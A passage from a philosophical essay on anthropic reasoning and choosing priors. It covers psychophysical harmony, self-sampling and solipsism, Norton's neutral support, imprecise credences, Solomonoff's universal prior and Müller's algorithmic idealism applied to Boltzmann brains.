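| Laws we treat as equally likely | Harmony by chance | Probability of design |
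|---|---|---|
| Each state gets a different one of the three feelings | 1 in 6 | 23% |
| Each state gets any of the three feelings | 1 in 27 | 57% |
| As above, with a buzzing noise as a fourth feeling | 1 in 64 | 76% |
| The more strongly a state makes you seek something, the better it feels, or the worse | 1 in 2 | 9% |

A real brain has far more than three states, so the first three methods would make harmony much less probable than this. The last method would still give 1 in 2, because it considers only two laws, one of which reverses the other. The reversed law seems at least as simple as most of the laws Cutter and Crummett have in mind.

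They would reply that the argument needs only a rough comparison. If the stars spelled out "I am the Alpha and the Omega", that would be strong evidence for God. The probability of that exact message might be below 1 in 10,000 if God existed, but it would only need to be far lower if God did not exist. This is a good answer to anyone who demands exact figures. But we can make the comparison for the stars because we know roughly how they come to be where they are, and so know that such a message would be extraordinarily unlikely by chance. For harmony, the comparison itself depends on the weights. It holds if every reasonable weighting makes harmony much less likely without design, and the last row gives some reason to doubt that every one does.

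Physicalists might try to avoid the problem by saying that pain just is the brain state that causes avoidance, so neither could have occurred without the other. Cutter and Crummett answer that physicalism in general says only that pain is some physical state. Before looking, you could not have known which one, so you should have spread your probability over many possible identities, most of them disharmonious. This reply preserves the argument, but the possibilities are now different answers we might have given before we knew the facts, rather than different ways the world could have been. Norton would again object to treating all the answers as equally probable.

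Schmid points out in *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony* that laws connecting physical states to experiences produce no experiences unless the universe contains those states. For example, a law might connect pain only to a pattern of matter that never occurs. We may therefore need a measure over combinations of laws and physical states, which is even harder to justify than one over laws alone.

### Selection among possible worlds

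Many universes with different constants might explain why ours permits life, because nobody would exist to observe the lifeless ones. Cutter and Crummett argue that many universes with different psychophysical laws would not explain harmony in the same way. A creature with completely chaotic experiences might not count as an observer, but someone whose pleasure and pain were reversed would, and so would someone whose hearing alone made no sense. We would still be surprisingly lucky to have so much more harmony than an observer needs.

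Gómez-Torrente (2023) thinks, in *Consciousness, psychophysical harmony, and anthropic reasoning*, that selection can explain more than this. He supposes that all possible worlds exist, or at least a great many with different laws of experience. A mind that takes science or philosophy seriously must believe that its experiences give it a fairly complete and accurate picture of its surroundings, because if they seemed to be random noise, it would have no reason to trust any argument from observation. He then argues that the laws will also appear harmonious to any mind with such a picture. For example, if you usually see an apple when there is one in front of you, your experience will usually help to justify your reaching for it. It is therefore not surprising that people who discuss harmony seem to live in a harmonious world.

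If he is right that every such mind must see apparent harmony, he doesn't need a measure over worlds, because something true of every member of a class has probability 1 however we weight the members. He would need a measure if only most such minds saw apparent harmony.

However, reversed pleasure and pain seem to be an exception. A creature could see the stove accurately and study physics while enjoying its burns and fleeing from them. Gómez-Torrente doesn't count this as disharmony, because he doubts that any feeling can by itself justify a physical action. Anyone who disagrees with him will still find it surprising that our own feelings fit our behavior. His argument also explains only why the world appears harmonious. It would appear just as harmonious to a mind whose experiences were wrong in ways it could not detect, so the argument gives us no reason to think our own experiences are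 accurate.

*Harmony in a panpsychist world* (Saad 2022) proposes a different kind of selection. If you picked an experience and a state at random, the experience would almost certainly give no reason for being in that state. Harmony, where the experience does give such a reason, therefore needs explaining, just as a sonnet typed by a monkey would. But the sonnet would be less remarkable if monkeys had typed an enormous number of pages. Panpsychism is the view that consciousness exists throughout nature, perhaps even in particles. If it is true, our harmonious experiences are a few cases among a vast number, most of which are not harmonious. Saad concludes that harmony is evidence for panpsychism over the view that nearly all conscious beings are living things.

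To explain why you in particular have harmonious experiences, panpsychists would have to add that only a creature with such experiences could ask the question. Otherwise they would face a new puzzle, because it seems remarkable that you are human if conscious particles vastly outnumber human beings.

### Being human

Suppose, for example, that there are 8 billion people and 800 billion fish, and that either all the fish are conscious or none are. If your reference class contains every conscious being, then under SSA the probability of being human is 1 if fish are not conscious and 1/101 if they are. Suppose also that studying the brains and behaviour of fish had made you 90% sure that they are conscious. Learning that you are human would reduce your confidence to about 8%, for the same reason that it counted against life on Jupiter.

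FIC gives the same likelihoods when it uses the same class. Brewer and colleagues say that being a conscious human is weak evidence that humans make up a large share of conscious beings, and that solipsism, the view that you are the only conscious being, fits this evidence best. Your evidence is more probable the larger the share of conscious beings who are like you, and that share is at its maximum if you are the only one.

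The hypothesis that best fits the evidence can still be very improbable if its prior probability is low enough. But the evidence can also be strong. For example, being human favours the hypothesis that no fish are conscious over the hypothesis that all fish are by 101 to 1.

*The Noonday Argument* (Lacki 2021) treats this drift towards solipsism as a refutation of the reasoning that produces it. The paper takes its name from a parody of the Doomsday argument. About 109 billion people have been born so far. A teacher argues that we shouldn't expect to be at the centre of anything, so we can be 95% sure that we are not near the middle of human history. The teacher concludes, with the same confidence, that the number of people still to be born is not between roughly 98 and 120 billion, though it could be zero or many trillions. This is as valid as Gott's claim that we are probably not near the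 beginning or end, because a random position is equally unlikely to fall in any narrow band we choose.

Lacki concludes that the Doomsday argument depends only on the number of positions and gives no special role to the beginning or end of history. SSA therefore counts against large populations of every kind, including the population of other people.

Suppose you give solipsism a prior probability of one in a billion. If you are the only conscious being, the probability that a randomly chosen conscious being is you is 1. If all 109 billion people who have ever lived were conscious, it is 1 in 109 billion. The odds in favour of solipsism become about 109 to 1, so you should be 99% sure that nobody else has ever been conscious. The Strong Self-Sampling Assumption leads to an even more extreme conclusion because it also counts moments of experience. If each moment lasts 100 seconds and the average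 life in history lasted ten years, each life contains about 3 million moments. By the same reasoning, you should then conclude that your own past never happened and only the present moment is real.

Lacki notes that the argument for solipsism does extremely well on Bostrom's test, which is how many reference classes an argument works with. Solipsism follows whether your class contains all observers, all animals with backbones, all humans or all humans now alive. The argument fails only when the class is about as narrow as you in this instant. You could block it by giving solipsism a prior far below 1 in 109 billion, but it is hard to see what would justify such confidence that solipsism is false before considering any evidence about other people.

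### Keeping two kinds of fact apart

Lacki first points out that solipsism is a set of hypotheses, since the only conscious being might have been you, Cleopatra or anyone else. If you divide solipsism's prior of one in a billion equally among 109 billion possible people, the version in which you are the only conscious being gets one part in 109 billion of that prior. This cancels the advantage that version had, so solipsism keeps a probability of one in a billion. Solipsism gained so much at first only because you were specified in advance as the one conscious being, and Zuboff's argument also depended on specifying you in advance.

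This doesn't help with fish, since hardly anyone thinks that "only fish are conscious" deserves as much probability as "only humans are conscious". Lacki therefore also proposes separating facts about the world from facts about who you are. "Mary is the 109 billionth human" can count for or against a theory of the world, but "I am Mary" cannot do so directly. A particular human is certain to be conscious whether or not fish are, so that human's consciousness is not evidence about whether fish are conscious.

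He gives a good reason for treating the case of fish differently from an ordinary random draw. If the number of conscious minds were fixed at 8 billion, so that either all of them were people or only 80 million were people and the rest were fish, being human would be evidence against conscious fish. But conscious fish would add to the number of minds without making any people unconscious.

The method still allows ordinary science. Suppose 100 people at a conference each draw a ball from an urn, look at it and put it back. The urn contains either one ball or ten, numbered from 1, with equal probability. You draw ball 1. Knowing only that somebody drew ball 1 wouldn't help, because that was almost certain either way. Lacki instead lists every possible combination of who drew which ball. With one ball, the only possibility is that everyone draws ball 1. With ten balls, there are 10^100 possibilities,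 and you draw ball 1 in a tenth of them. The probability that there are ten balls falls from 1/2 to 1/11, the usual answer, and you don't have to assume that you are a random member of the conference.

Names help less when people can't tell which observer they are. In a version of Sleeping Beauty, experimenters wake you either on Monday only or on both Monday and Tuesday, and you don't know how they chose. Each day you wake, they tell you how a coin landed, but a friend reveals that the results are invented. The experimenters' plan is either to say "heads" on Monday and "tails" on Tuesday, or the reverse. You wake and hear "heads". If they wake you only on Monday, you hear this under just one of the two plans, but if they wake you on both days, you hear it at some point under either plan. The simplest form of Lacki's method therefore favours two awakenings by 2 to 1. It would do the same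 if they said "tails", so you could predict this shift towards two awakenings before they spoke, even though what they say is obviously no evidence about the number of awakenings.

He calculates the probabilities separately for each day it might be and averages them, using weights that change as you learn where you are. Hearing "heads" leaves the odds even, because with two awakenings each plan fits only one of the two days. If you then learn that it is Monday, you drop the calculation for Tuesday and the odds remain even. SSA would have favoured one awakening by 2 to 1 at that point.

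This is the double halfer's answer, and it has the same drawback. Lacki accepts that the method isn't strictly Bayesian, because changing the weights can restore probability that earlier evidence had taken away. The method also assumes a finite number of places where you might be. For an infinite universe, Lacki suggests replacing the weights with densities or grouping regions that nobody could tell apart. He would allow the weights to reflect only information available when the observations began, because if you could always update them to favour whichever region matched your results, no observation could count against any theory.

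## What can be done when the possibilities are unknown?

Lacki's method starts from a list of every combination of who might have observed what. Most other methods also need a list of possibilities and a way to weight them. If you can't provide these, you could reason without probabilities, use many probability distributions at once, or adopt a single distribution designed for every problem.

### Ignorance and improbability

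Suppose someone asks you whether Shakespeare's *The Tempest* has exactly 16,633 words. As Benétreau-Dupin (2014) points out in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, if 20,000 totals seem equally plausible, the usual Bayesian answer is a probability of 1/20,000. You should also give a tiny probability to the claim that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay for *Forbidden Planet*, a 1956 film based on the play. But only the screenplay claim would astonish you if it turned out to be true.

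Norton thinks cosmologists often miss this difference between having no evidence for a claim and having evidence against it. He imagines two theories on which Planck's constant, *h*, varies from one universe to another. On one theory, a random process produces the universes, and its probabilities for *h* are spread over a wide range, so we have good evidence that *h* in any one universe lies outside a given small interval. On the other theory, we know only that *h* varies, so we have no reason to think it lies inside the interval or outside it. Probabilities can't express the second case, because the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1, so if we give the interval a low probability, we have to be confident that *h* lies outside it.

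Norton instead gives 1 to whatever our background knowledge guarantees, 0 to whatever it rules out, and the same neutral value, *I*, to every other claim. His infinite lottery logic had three values for outcomes that were neither certain nor impossible, but complete neutrality has only one.

He derives this rule by redescribing the constant. If our evidence is neutral about *h*, it supports "between 0 and 1" and "between 1 and 2" equally. It should be just as neutral about *h*², so it also supports the same two ranges for *h*² equally. But *h*² is between 1 and 2 when *h* is between 1 and about 1.41. The intervals from 1 to 2 and from 1 to 1.41 therefore both have the same support as the interval from 0 to 1, although one contains the other. Further redescriptions extend this to every interval. Pruss met the same difficulty when he replaced *K* with e^(−*K*), but he treated it as a problem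 to solve, whereas Norton takes it to show what ignorance is like. Norton had already concluded in *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008) that complete ignorance is not a probability distribution.

Negation leads to the same rule. Complete neutrality should treat a claim and its negation alike, and an interval can't have less support than a smaller interval inside it. The support for different values of *h* must therefore satisfy

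at most 1 ≤ at most 2 = more than 2 ≤ more than 1 = at most 1

Since this chain begins and ends with the same claim, all four claims have equal support.

### The inductive disjunctive fallacy

If you give each of many claims a small probability and join enough of them with "or", the combined claim becomes nearly certain. Norton calls this the inductive disjunctive fallacy when the small probabilities represent only ignorance. If each claim instead has the neutral value *I*, joining them with "or" still gives *I*, unless the combination covers every possibility.

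Norton's clearest example is Peter van Inwagen's answer to the question of why there is anything at all. There is only one possible world with nothing in it, but infinitely many with something in them. If every world is equally likely to be the real one, the probability that there is nothing is zero. Van Inwagen was unhappy with this argument and asked what was wrong with it. Norton answers that we know nothing that bears on which world is real, so we have no reason to favour "one of the worlds with something in it" over "the empty world".

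Norton brings the same charge against Bostrom's simulation argument, which makes "you are one of the simulated people" almost certain by combining many individuals. The charge is less convincing there. Nobody knows how to count possible worlds, but in the story of the emeralds we know that 5,000 people live in one century and three in the other. It is hard to believe that "you are one of the 5,000" has no more support than "you are this one of the three".

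### How a guess becomes 95% confidence

Norton also objects to the common view that priors don't matter much because evidence will eventually correct them. Suppose a constant could have any of infinitely many values, *k*1, *k*2, *k*3 and so on, and you have no idea which. You can't give them all the same positive probability, so you assign probabilities arbitrarily, including 0.00095 for *k*135 and 0.00005 for *k*136. You then learn that the right value is among the first 1,000, then among the first 500, then between *k*100 and *k*200, and finally that it is either *k*135 or *k*136. Each step rules out other values but leaves the ratio between these two at 19 to 1. You are now 95% sure of *k*135, although the evidence has never favoured it over *k*136.

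To avoid this, Norton proposes that if your background knowledge is neutral between two theories that both guarantee the evidence, you should remain neutral after learning the evidence. You then have no preference between *k*135 and *k*136.

A Bayesian could reply that it was careless to give neighbouring values such different priors. Priors that decrease smoothly would leave you close to 50% for each. This is fair if the order of the values means something, as it does for a mass or a length. If the numbers are only labels, smooth priors are no more justified than any others.

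### Doomsday without the shift

Norton applies this to a version of the Doomsday argument in which a process has lasted *t* years so far and will last *T* years in total. If you are equally likely to find yourself at any moment of it, the probability density for observing *t* is 1/*T*. Observing *t* then favours a total of 1,000 years over a total of 10,000 years by 10 to 1. Norton objects that we only meant that no moment was special. The factor 1/*T* comes from requiring the probabilities of all the moments to add up to 1.

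He first replaces the evidence with the weaker fact that *T* is greater than *t*. Every total above *t* guarantees this, so by his rule we should remain neutral between them. However, a Bayesian who used only this fact would not find a shift either, since the fact has a likelihood of 1 for every total above *t*. So the shift disappears here because he weakened the evidence, not because of the new logic.

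His next analysis uses the exact value of *t*. If we know nothing about how long such processes last, it shouldn't matter whether we measure time in days or years. Norton shows that the posterior density must then be proportional to 1/*T*. But the total weight of this density is infinite, and only a finite part of it falls before any date we name. So although any earlier date still has more support than any later one in a direct comparison, all the support goes to the process ending after whatever date we name.

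Norton concludes that probabilities are unsuitable here. We also don't know whether observers are spread evenly over years, births, volumes of space or something else, so our conclusion shouldn't change if we stretch or squeeze the time scale. This requirement gives every finite interval after *t* the same neutral support, so the shift towards an early end disappears.

Many other claims have the same support. For example, "Humanity will end within the next century" has the same support as "humanity will end within the next billion years", although the second must be true if the first is. The analysis also assumes that we have no other relevant evidence. Someone who gave an early end a prior of 5% after studying nuclear war and disease was not neutral, and Norton admits that he has no complete logic that covers both neutral and unfavourable evidence.

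### Can a neutral state learn?

Benétreau-Dupin objects that it is unclear how Norton's neutral value could ever change in response to evidence. Suppose you know that a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and you are neutral about which. You toss it ten times and get ten heads. This result is about 3.5 billion times as likely if the coin favours heads as if it favours tails. Anyone who began with equal probabilities would now be almost certain that it favours heads. Norton's rule applies only when both theories guarantee the evidence, so it gives no result here.

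Norton later agreed that this was a serious problem. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he recalls spending a long time looking for a system that could start from complete neutrality and then learn, but his efforts "failed, again and again". He concluded that no such system is possible, so any rules of inference that let evidence make a real difference must start with more than neutrality.

Norton's solution is to look for facts that justify a particular kind of reasoning. If a radioactive atom has a known chance of decaying, we should use that chance as our probability. If a measurement is subject to many small, independent errors, we are justified in using a bell curve for the total error. In the example of the coin, the two known biases provide the likelihoods, though we still need a reason for the priors. Someone wondering which kind of universe to expect has no such facts, and Norton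 thinks they should draw no conclusion.

### A committee of priors

Benétreau-Dupin keeps probabilities but doesn't require you to have exactly one for each claim. His approach, called imprecise credences, represents your opinion with a set of probability functions. The philosopher Jim Joyce compares this set to a committee. Each member is an ordinary Bayesian with a different prior, and all of them update on the same evidence. Your opinion consists only of what they agree on.

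In Benétreau-Dupin's example, the committee has three members, who consider three rival claims. Each member gives a different claim a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each. The committee's probability for every claim therefore ranges from 0.05 to 0.9, and it prefers none of them. Giving each claim a probability of 1/3 would also treat them alike, but it would make each claim less likely than its negation. The members don't all agree on that, because for each claim, one member thinks it is probably true.

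Such a committee can learn. Suppose each new piece of evidence is ten times as likely on the first claim as on either of the others, and the pieces are independent:

| Pieces of evidence | First claim, highest member | First claim, lowest members | Range if the committee has every possible prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.34 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.84 | 0 to 1 |
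| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.98 | 0 to 1 |

After three pieces of evidence, all three members are at least 98% sure of the first claim. But if the committee includes every possible prior, then for any finite amount of evidence, some members start so close to zero that they stay near it. The range never narrows, so representing complete ignorance with a committee allows no more learning than Norton's neutral state does.

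Statisticians who use these methods therefore exclude the priors that evidence changes least and settle for "near-ignorance", but they have to decide which priors to exclude. If the lowest prior in the example were one in a million instead of 0.05, three pieces of evidence would raise it only to about 0.1%. The committee still improves on a single arbitrary prior because it shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of prior. With *k*135 and *k*136, a committee containing both your original prior and one with the two numbers swapped would give a range of 5% to 95%.

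### Norton's objection to the committee

Norton replies that an ignorant person holds none of the possible beliefs, rather than all of them at once. He also thinks that a committee of probability functions describes uncertainty about which probabilities to use, whereas he wants to describe ignorance about which outcome is true. In his view, the committee uses additive functions to imitate a non-additive logic. Benétreau-Dupin answers that nobody holds all the members' beliefs at once, since a person's opinion contains only what the members have in common.

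But each member's probabilities still add up. In the example, "the first or the second claim" ranges from 0.10 to 0.95, compared with 0.05 to 0.90 for the first claim alone, and every member finds the combined claim more probable. Benétreau-Dupin suggests conventions that would stop this difference from mattering. One is to treat all probabilities above 0.9 as equally favourable and all those below 0.1 as equally unfavourable. Another is interval dominance, under which the committee prefers one claim to another only if the preferred claim's lowest probability is higher than the other's highest. The combined claim's lowest probability (0.10) is below the first claim's highest (0.90), so under this rule the committee has no preference.

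He admits that interval dominance is often too strict to be useful. With a suitable set of priors, it even prevents any measured value of the cosmological constant from supporting Weinberg's explanation. The rule would be an odd choice here anyway, because a bet that pays on either of two claims is plainly better than one that pays only on the first. Norton is right that the committee doesn't reproduce his logic, but that seems to be an advantage here.

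Benétreau-Dupin also uses imprecise credences against the Doomsday argument. He represents ignorance about the total number of humans by an infinite set of priors and concludes that the set makes no prediction. A set can achieve this if, for any total you name, some of its priors give almost all their probability to larger totals. But updating still shifts each prior towards smaller totals. If the priors instead cover only two possible totals, 200 billion and 200 trillion people, and give the smaller one a probability between 1% and 20%, its posterior probability lies between 91% and 99.6%, so imprecision hardly weakens the argument in this case.

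Disagreement about the reference class makes much more difference. If every member gives the smaller total a prior of 5%, but some include our remote descendants in their class and others don't, the committee's answers range from 5% to 98%. That range seems a fairly accurate summary of what the argument establishes, though someone still has to decide which reference classes members may use.

### A prior over every program

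In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a single prior that would cover every pattern a computer could produce. Imagine a universal computer, which can run any program, and choose its program by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular program of length ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so one of 10 bits has a probability of about 1 in 1,000 and one of 30 bits about 1 in a billion. The probability of some data *x* is the chance that the output begins with *x*:

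M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*))

The sum runs over the shortest programs that make the output begin with *x*, leaving out longer ones that merely add unused bits. To predict the next bit, we compare M(*x*0) with M(*x*1), the probabilities of the data followed by a 0 and by a 1.

This makes precise the idea that simpler explanations are more likely. Matolcsi, in the forum post *Probabilities are not the right concept*, considers the hypothesis that the sun will rise every day until a certain date and never again. It fits all our evidence, but the program has to specify the date. If this takes 20 extra bits, the hypothesis is about a million times less probable than one without an end date.

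A theorem also shows that if the data come from any process whose probabilities a computer could calculate, predictions made with Solomonoff's prior will almost certainly converge to the true probabilities. The prior needs no catch-all for computable hypotheses because it includes all of them, even those nobody has thought of.

The theorem concerns the long run, however, and the prior depends on which universal computer we choose. Matolcsi imagines a computer whose programming language already contains the claim that Bigfoot is standing in the next room, so the hypothesis needs only a short program. The probabilities given by any two universal computers differ by at most a constant factor, but that factor could be as large as 2^100, or about 10^30, if one computer needs a 100-bit program to imitate the other. Enough evidence will overcome this, but you may have to decide whether to open the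 door before you have that evidence. The example of *k*135 and *k*136 has the same problem. If 135 takes two fewer bits to specify than 136, it is about four times as probable, but a different computer could reverse the ratio.

Nobody can calculate the prior exactly, either. Some programs run forever without producing any more output, and no general method can identify all of them. The prior could still be a useful ideal, since we could try to approximate it. A deeper objection is that it gives probability zero to anything a computer couldn't produce. Matolcsi repeats Wei Dai's question of what we should do if trustworthy aliens told us they had a device that could determine whether any program would ever stop. No computer can do this, so Solomonoff's prior would require us to be certain that the aliens were wrong. So there is still a catch-all, the hypothesis that the world is not computable.

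The prior also gives an observer in an easily described place more weight than a duplicate elsewhere, which few people would choose deliberately. This happens because a program that produces your experiences must describe the laws of nature and then pick out your place in the universe. Picking one planet from a billion billion takes about 60 bits, unless some feature makes it easier to describe. Matolcsi adds that if advanced civilisations simulate enough people like us, simulations may dominate the prior's predictions, and the probability of rain would then depend on why somebody might be simulating you.

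### Algorithmic idealism

The physicist Markus Müller uses Solomonoff's prior to avoid asking where you are in the universe. *Algorithmic Idealism* (Müller, 2026) begins with a dying patient who has arranged for technicians to scan his brain and simulate him on a computer. He asks his doctor whether he will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor replies that there is a human being now and there will be a simulation later, and that these are all the facts. Müller thinks the patient has asked a real question, and that the physical facts are not enough to answer it.

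In a talk also called *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller gives an example of how ordinary probability fails. A woman, Freya, enters a closed laboratory, where a machine duplicates her. Someone outside who doesn't know this might assign probabilities to what Freya will see. But afterwards there are two Freyas who see different things, so "what Freya sees" has no single value, and the outsider's probability space doesn't fit the experiment.

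Müller's theory has two postulates. The first is that at each moment you are completely described by a "self state", an abstract pattern that includes your memories as well as information you aren't aware of. You are this pattern, not a copy of it somewhere in a physical world. The second is that a universal method of induction gives the probability of each self state you could be in next. Müller means this as a law of nature, so the probability is an objective chance whether or not you could calculate it.

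In the simplest version of Müller's theory, the bit model, a self state is a finite string of 0s and 1s, and each step adds one bit. Solomonoff's prior gives the chance of each possible next bit. These chances depend on which universal computer is used, so Müller counts a result as a prediction only if it holds for all of them. This mostly limits the theory to self states that contain a lot of information.

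Müller proves that you may come to experience something like an external world, even though the theory doesn't assume one. If a computer could calculate a world's probabilities, there is a chance of at least 2^(−*K*) that your experiences will increasingly follow them. Here *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates what a particular observer in that world would experience. This minimum is higher for simple worlds because their programs are shorter, and Müller uses this to explain why we seem to live in a world with simple laws.

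### Boltzmann brains again

McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, debate whether this solves the Boltzmann brain problem. Müller says you are neither an ordinary observer nor a Boltzmann brain, because your self state is present in both. Asking which one you are is like asking whether the number five is the number of fingers on your left hand or your right. But you can still ask whether you will go on seeing an ordinary world or suddenly see everything dissolve into radiation. Müller argues that the first is far more likely, however many Boltzmann brains there are, because under universal induction, the regularities in your memories are likely to continue.

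One informal version of the argument is that the noise a Boltzmann brain would experience can't be compressed, so its probability is tiny. This isn't enough, because any particular sequence of 100 coin tosses is also extremely improbable, yet tossing a coin 100 times always produces one. McQueen and Müller say that this version is only a guide to the technical argument, which depends on whether a short program could account for both your past and what comes next. A program for a regular world that turns to noise at this moment has to specify the moment, just as the program for the sun's last day has to specify the day. If that took 40 extra bits, the change would have a probability of about one in a trillion.

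Müller therefore rejects Center Indifference, and his theory makes the 999 Boltzmann brains in Pittard's example irrelevant to what you should expect. He treats the simulation argument the same way, since the number of simulated people doesn't affect your chance of seeing something that reveals a simulation. His theory also implies that cosmologists can't reject a theory for predicting too many Boltzmann brains.

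McQueen, a philosopher, asks what these chances are chances of. If there is a self that moves from one pattern to the next, when a person splits into two it can go to only one of them, and the other seems to have no self. If there is no such self, it is unclear what connects one pattern to the next, because the theory has removed the physical world that normally provides the connection. Müller replies that both successors are equally conscious and that no further fact determines which one "you" became. He takes "What will happen to me next?" as a basic question that needs no definition of "me", just as physicists use the probabilities of quantum theory without agreeing on what they mean. He accepts that the comparison has limits. Physicists can check quantum probabilities by repeating an experiment and publishing the results, but no outsider can count how often people who enter a duplicator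 become the copy on the left.

### Does this supply the missing space?

The bit model provides a complete set of possibilities with a measure over them. You can apply it without a reference class, a count of Boltzmann brains or a theory of cosmology. But Müller obtains this by stipulating, as he openly acknowledges, that universal induction governs what happens to you.

Müller argues that we have evidence for his theory. It agrees with physics in ordinary situations and predicts that the world will appear simple and lawful, as it does. If the theory succeeds where everyone can check, we have some reason to trust it where only one person can. But other rules would succeed equally well. For example, someone could follow ordinary physics in everyday life and give equal probabilities to all the copies whenever a person is duplicated. This rule agrees with Müller's about every experiment anyone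 has done, but may disagree with it about the patient or Freya. Müller would say that his rule is the simplest extension of scientific method. Perhaps it is, but his second postulate already assumes that simplicity is a reliable guide in these cases.

The bit model is also unrealistic because an observer in it never forgets anything. Müller is working on a version that allows forgetting, but has so far proved the main results only for the version that doesn't. The revised text of *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), another paper on the theory, withdraws some earlier claims and describes the approach as an active research programme instead of a settled solution.

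McQueen's other objection raises the original problem in a new form, because you are aware of only part of your self state. In one of Müller's examples, an insect hasn't noticed the edge of a table, but its nervous system contains information about the edge, so the insect is likely to fall although it doesn't expect to. A Boltzmann brain might similarly contain unnoticed traces of the chaos around it, which would make its disintegration predictable. Müller answers that nearly all Boltzmann brains form by chance and so contain almost no information about their surroundings. That is a good answer about typical Boltzmann brains, but he concedes that the theory doesn't yet explain how you should make predictions when you don't know your whole self state. Many self states fit what you are aware of, and they can have different futures, so to work out what to expect, you would have to decide how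 much weight to give each.
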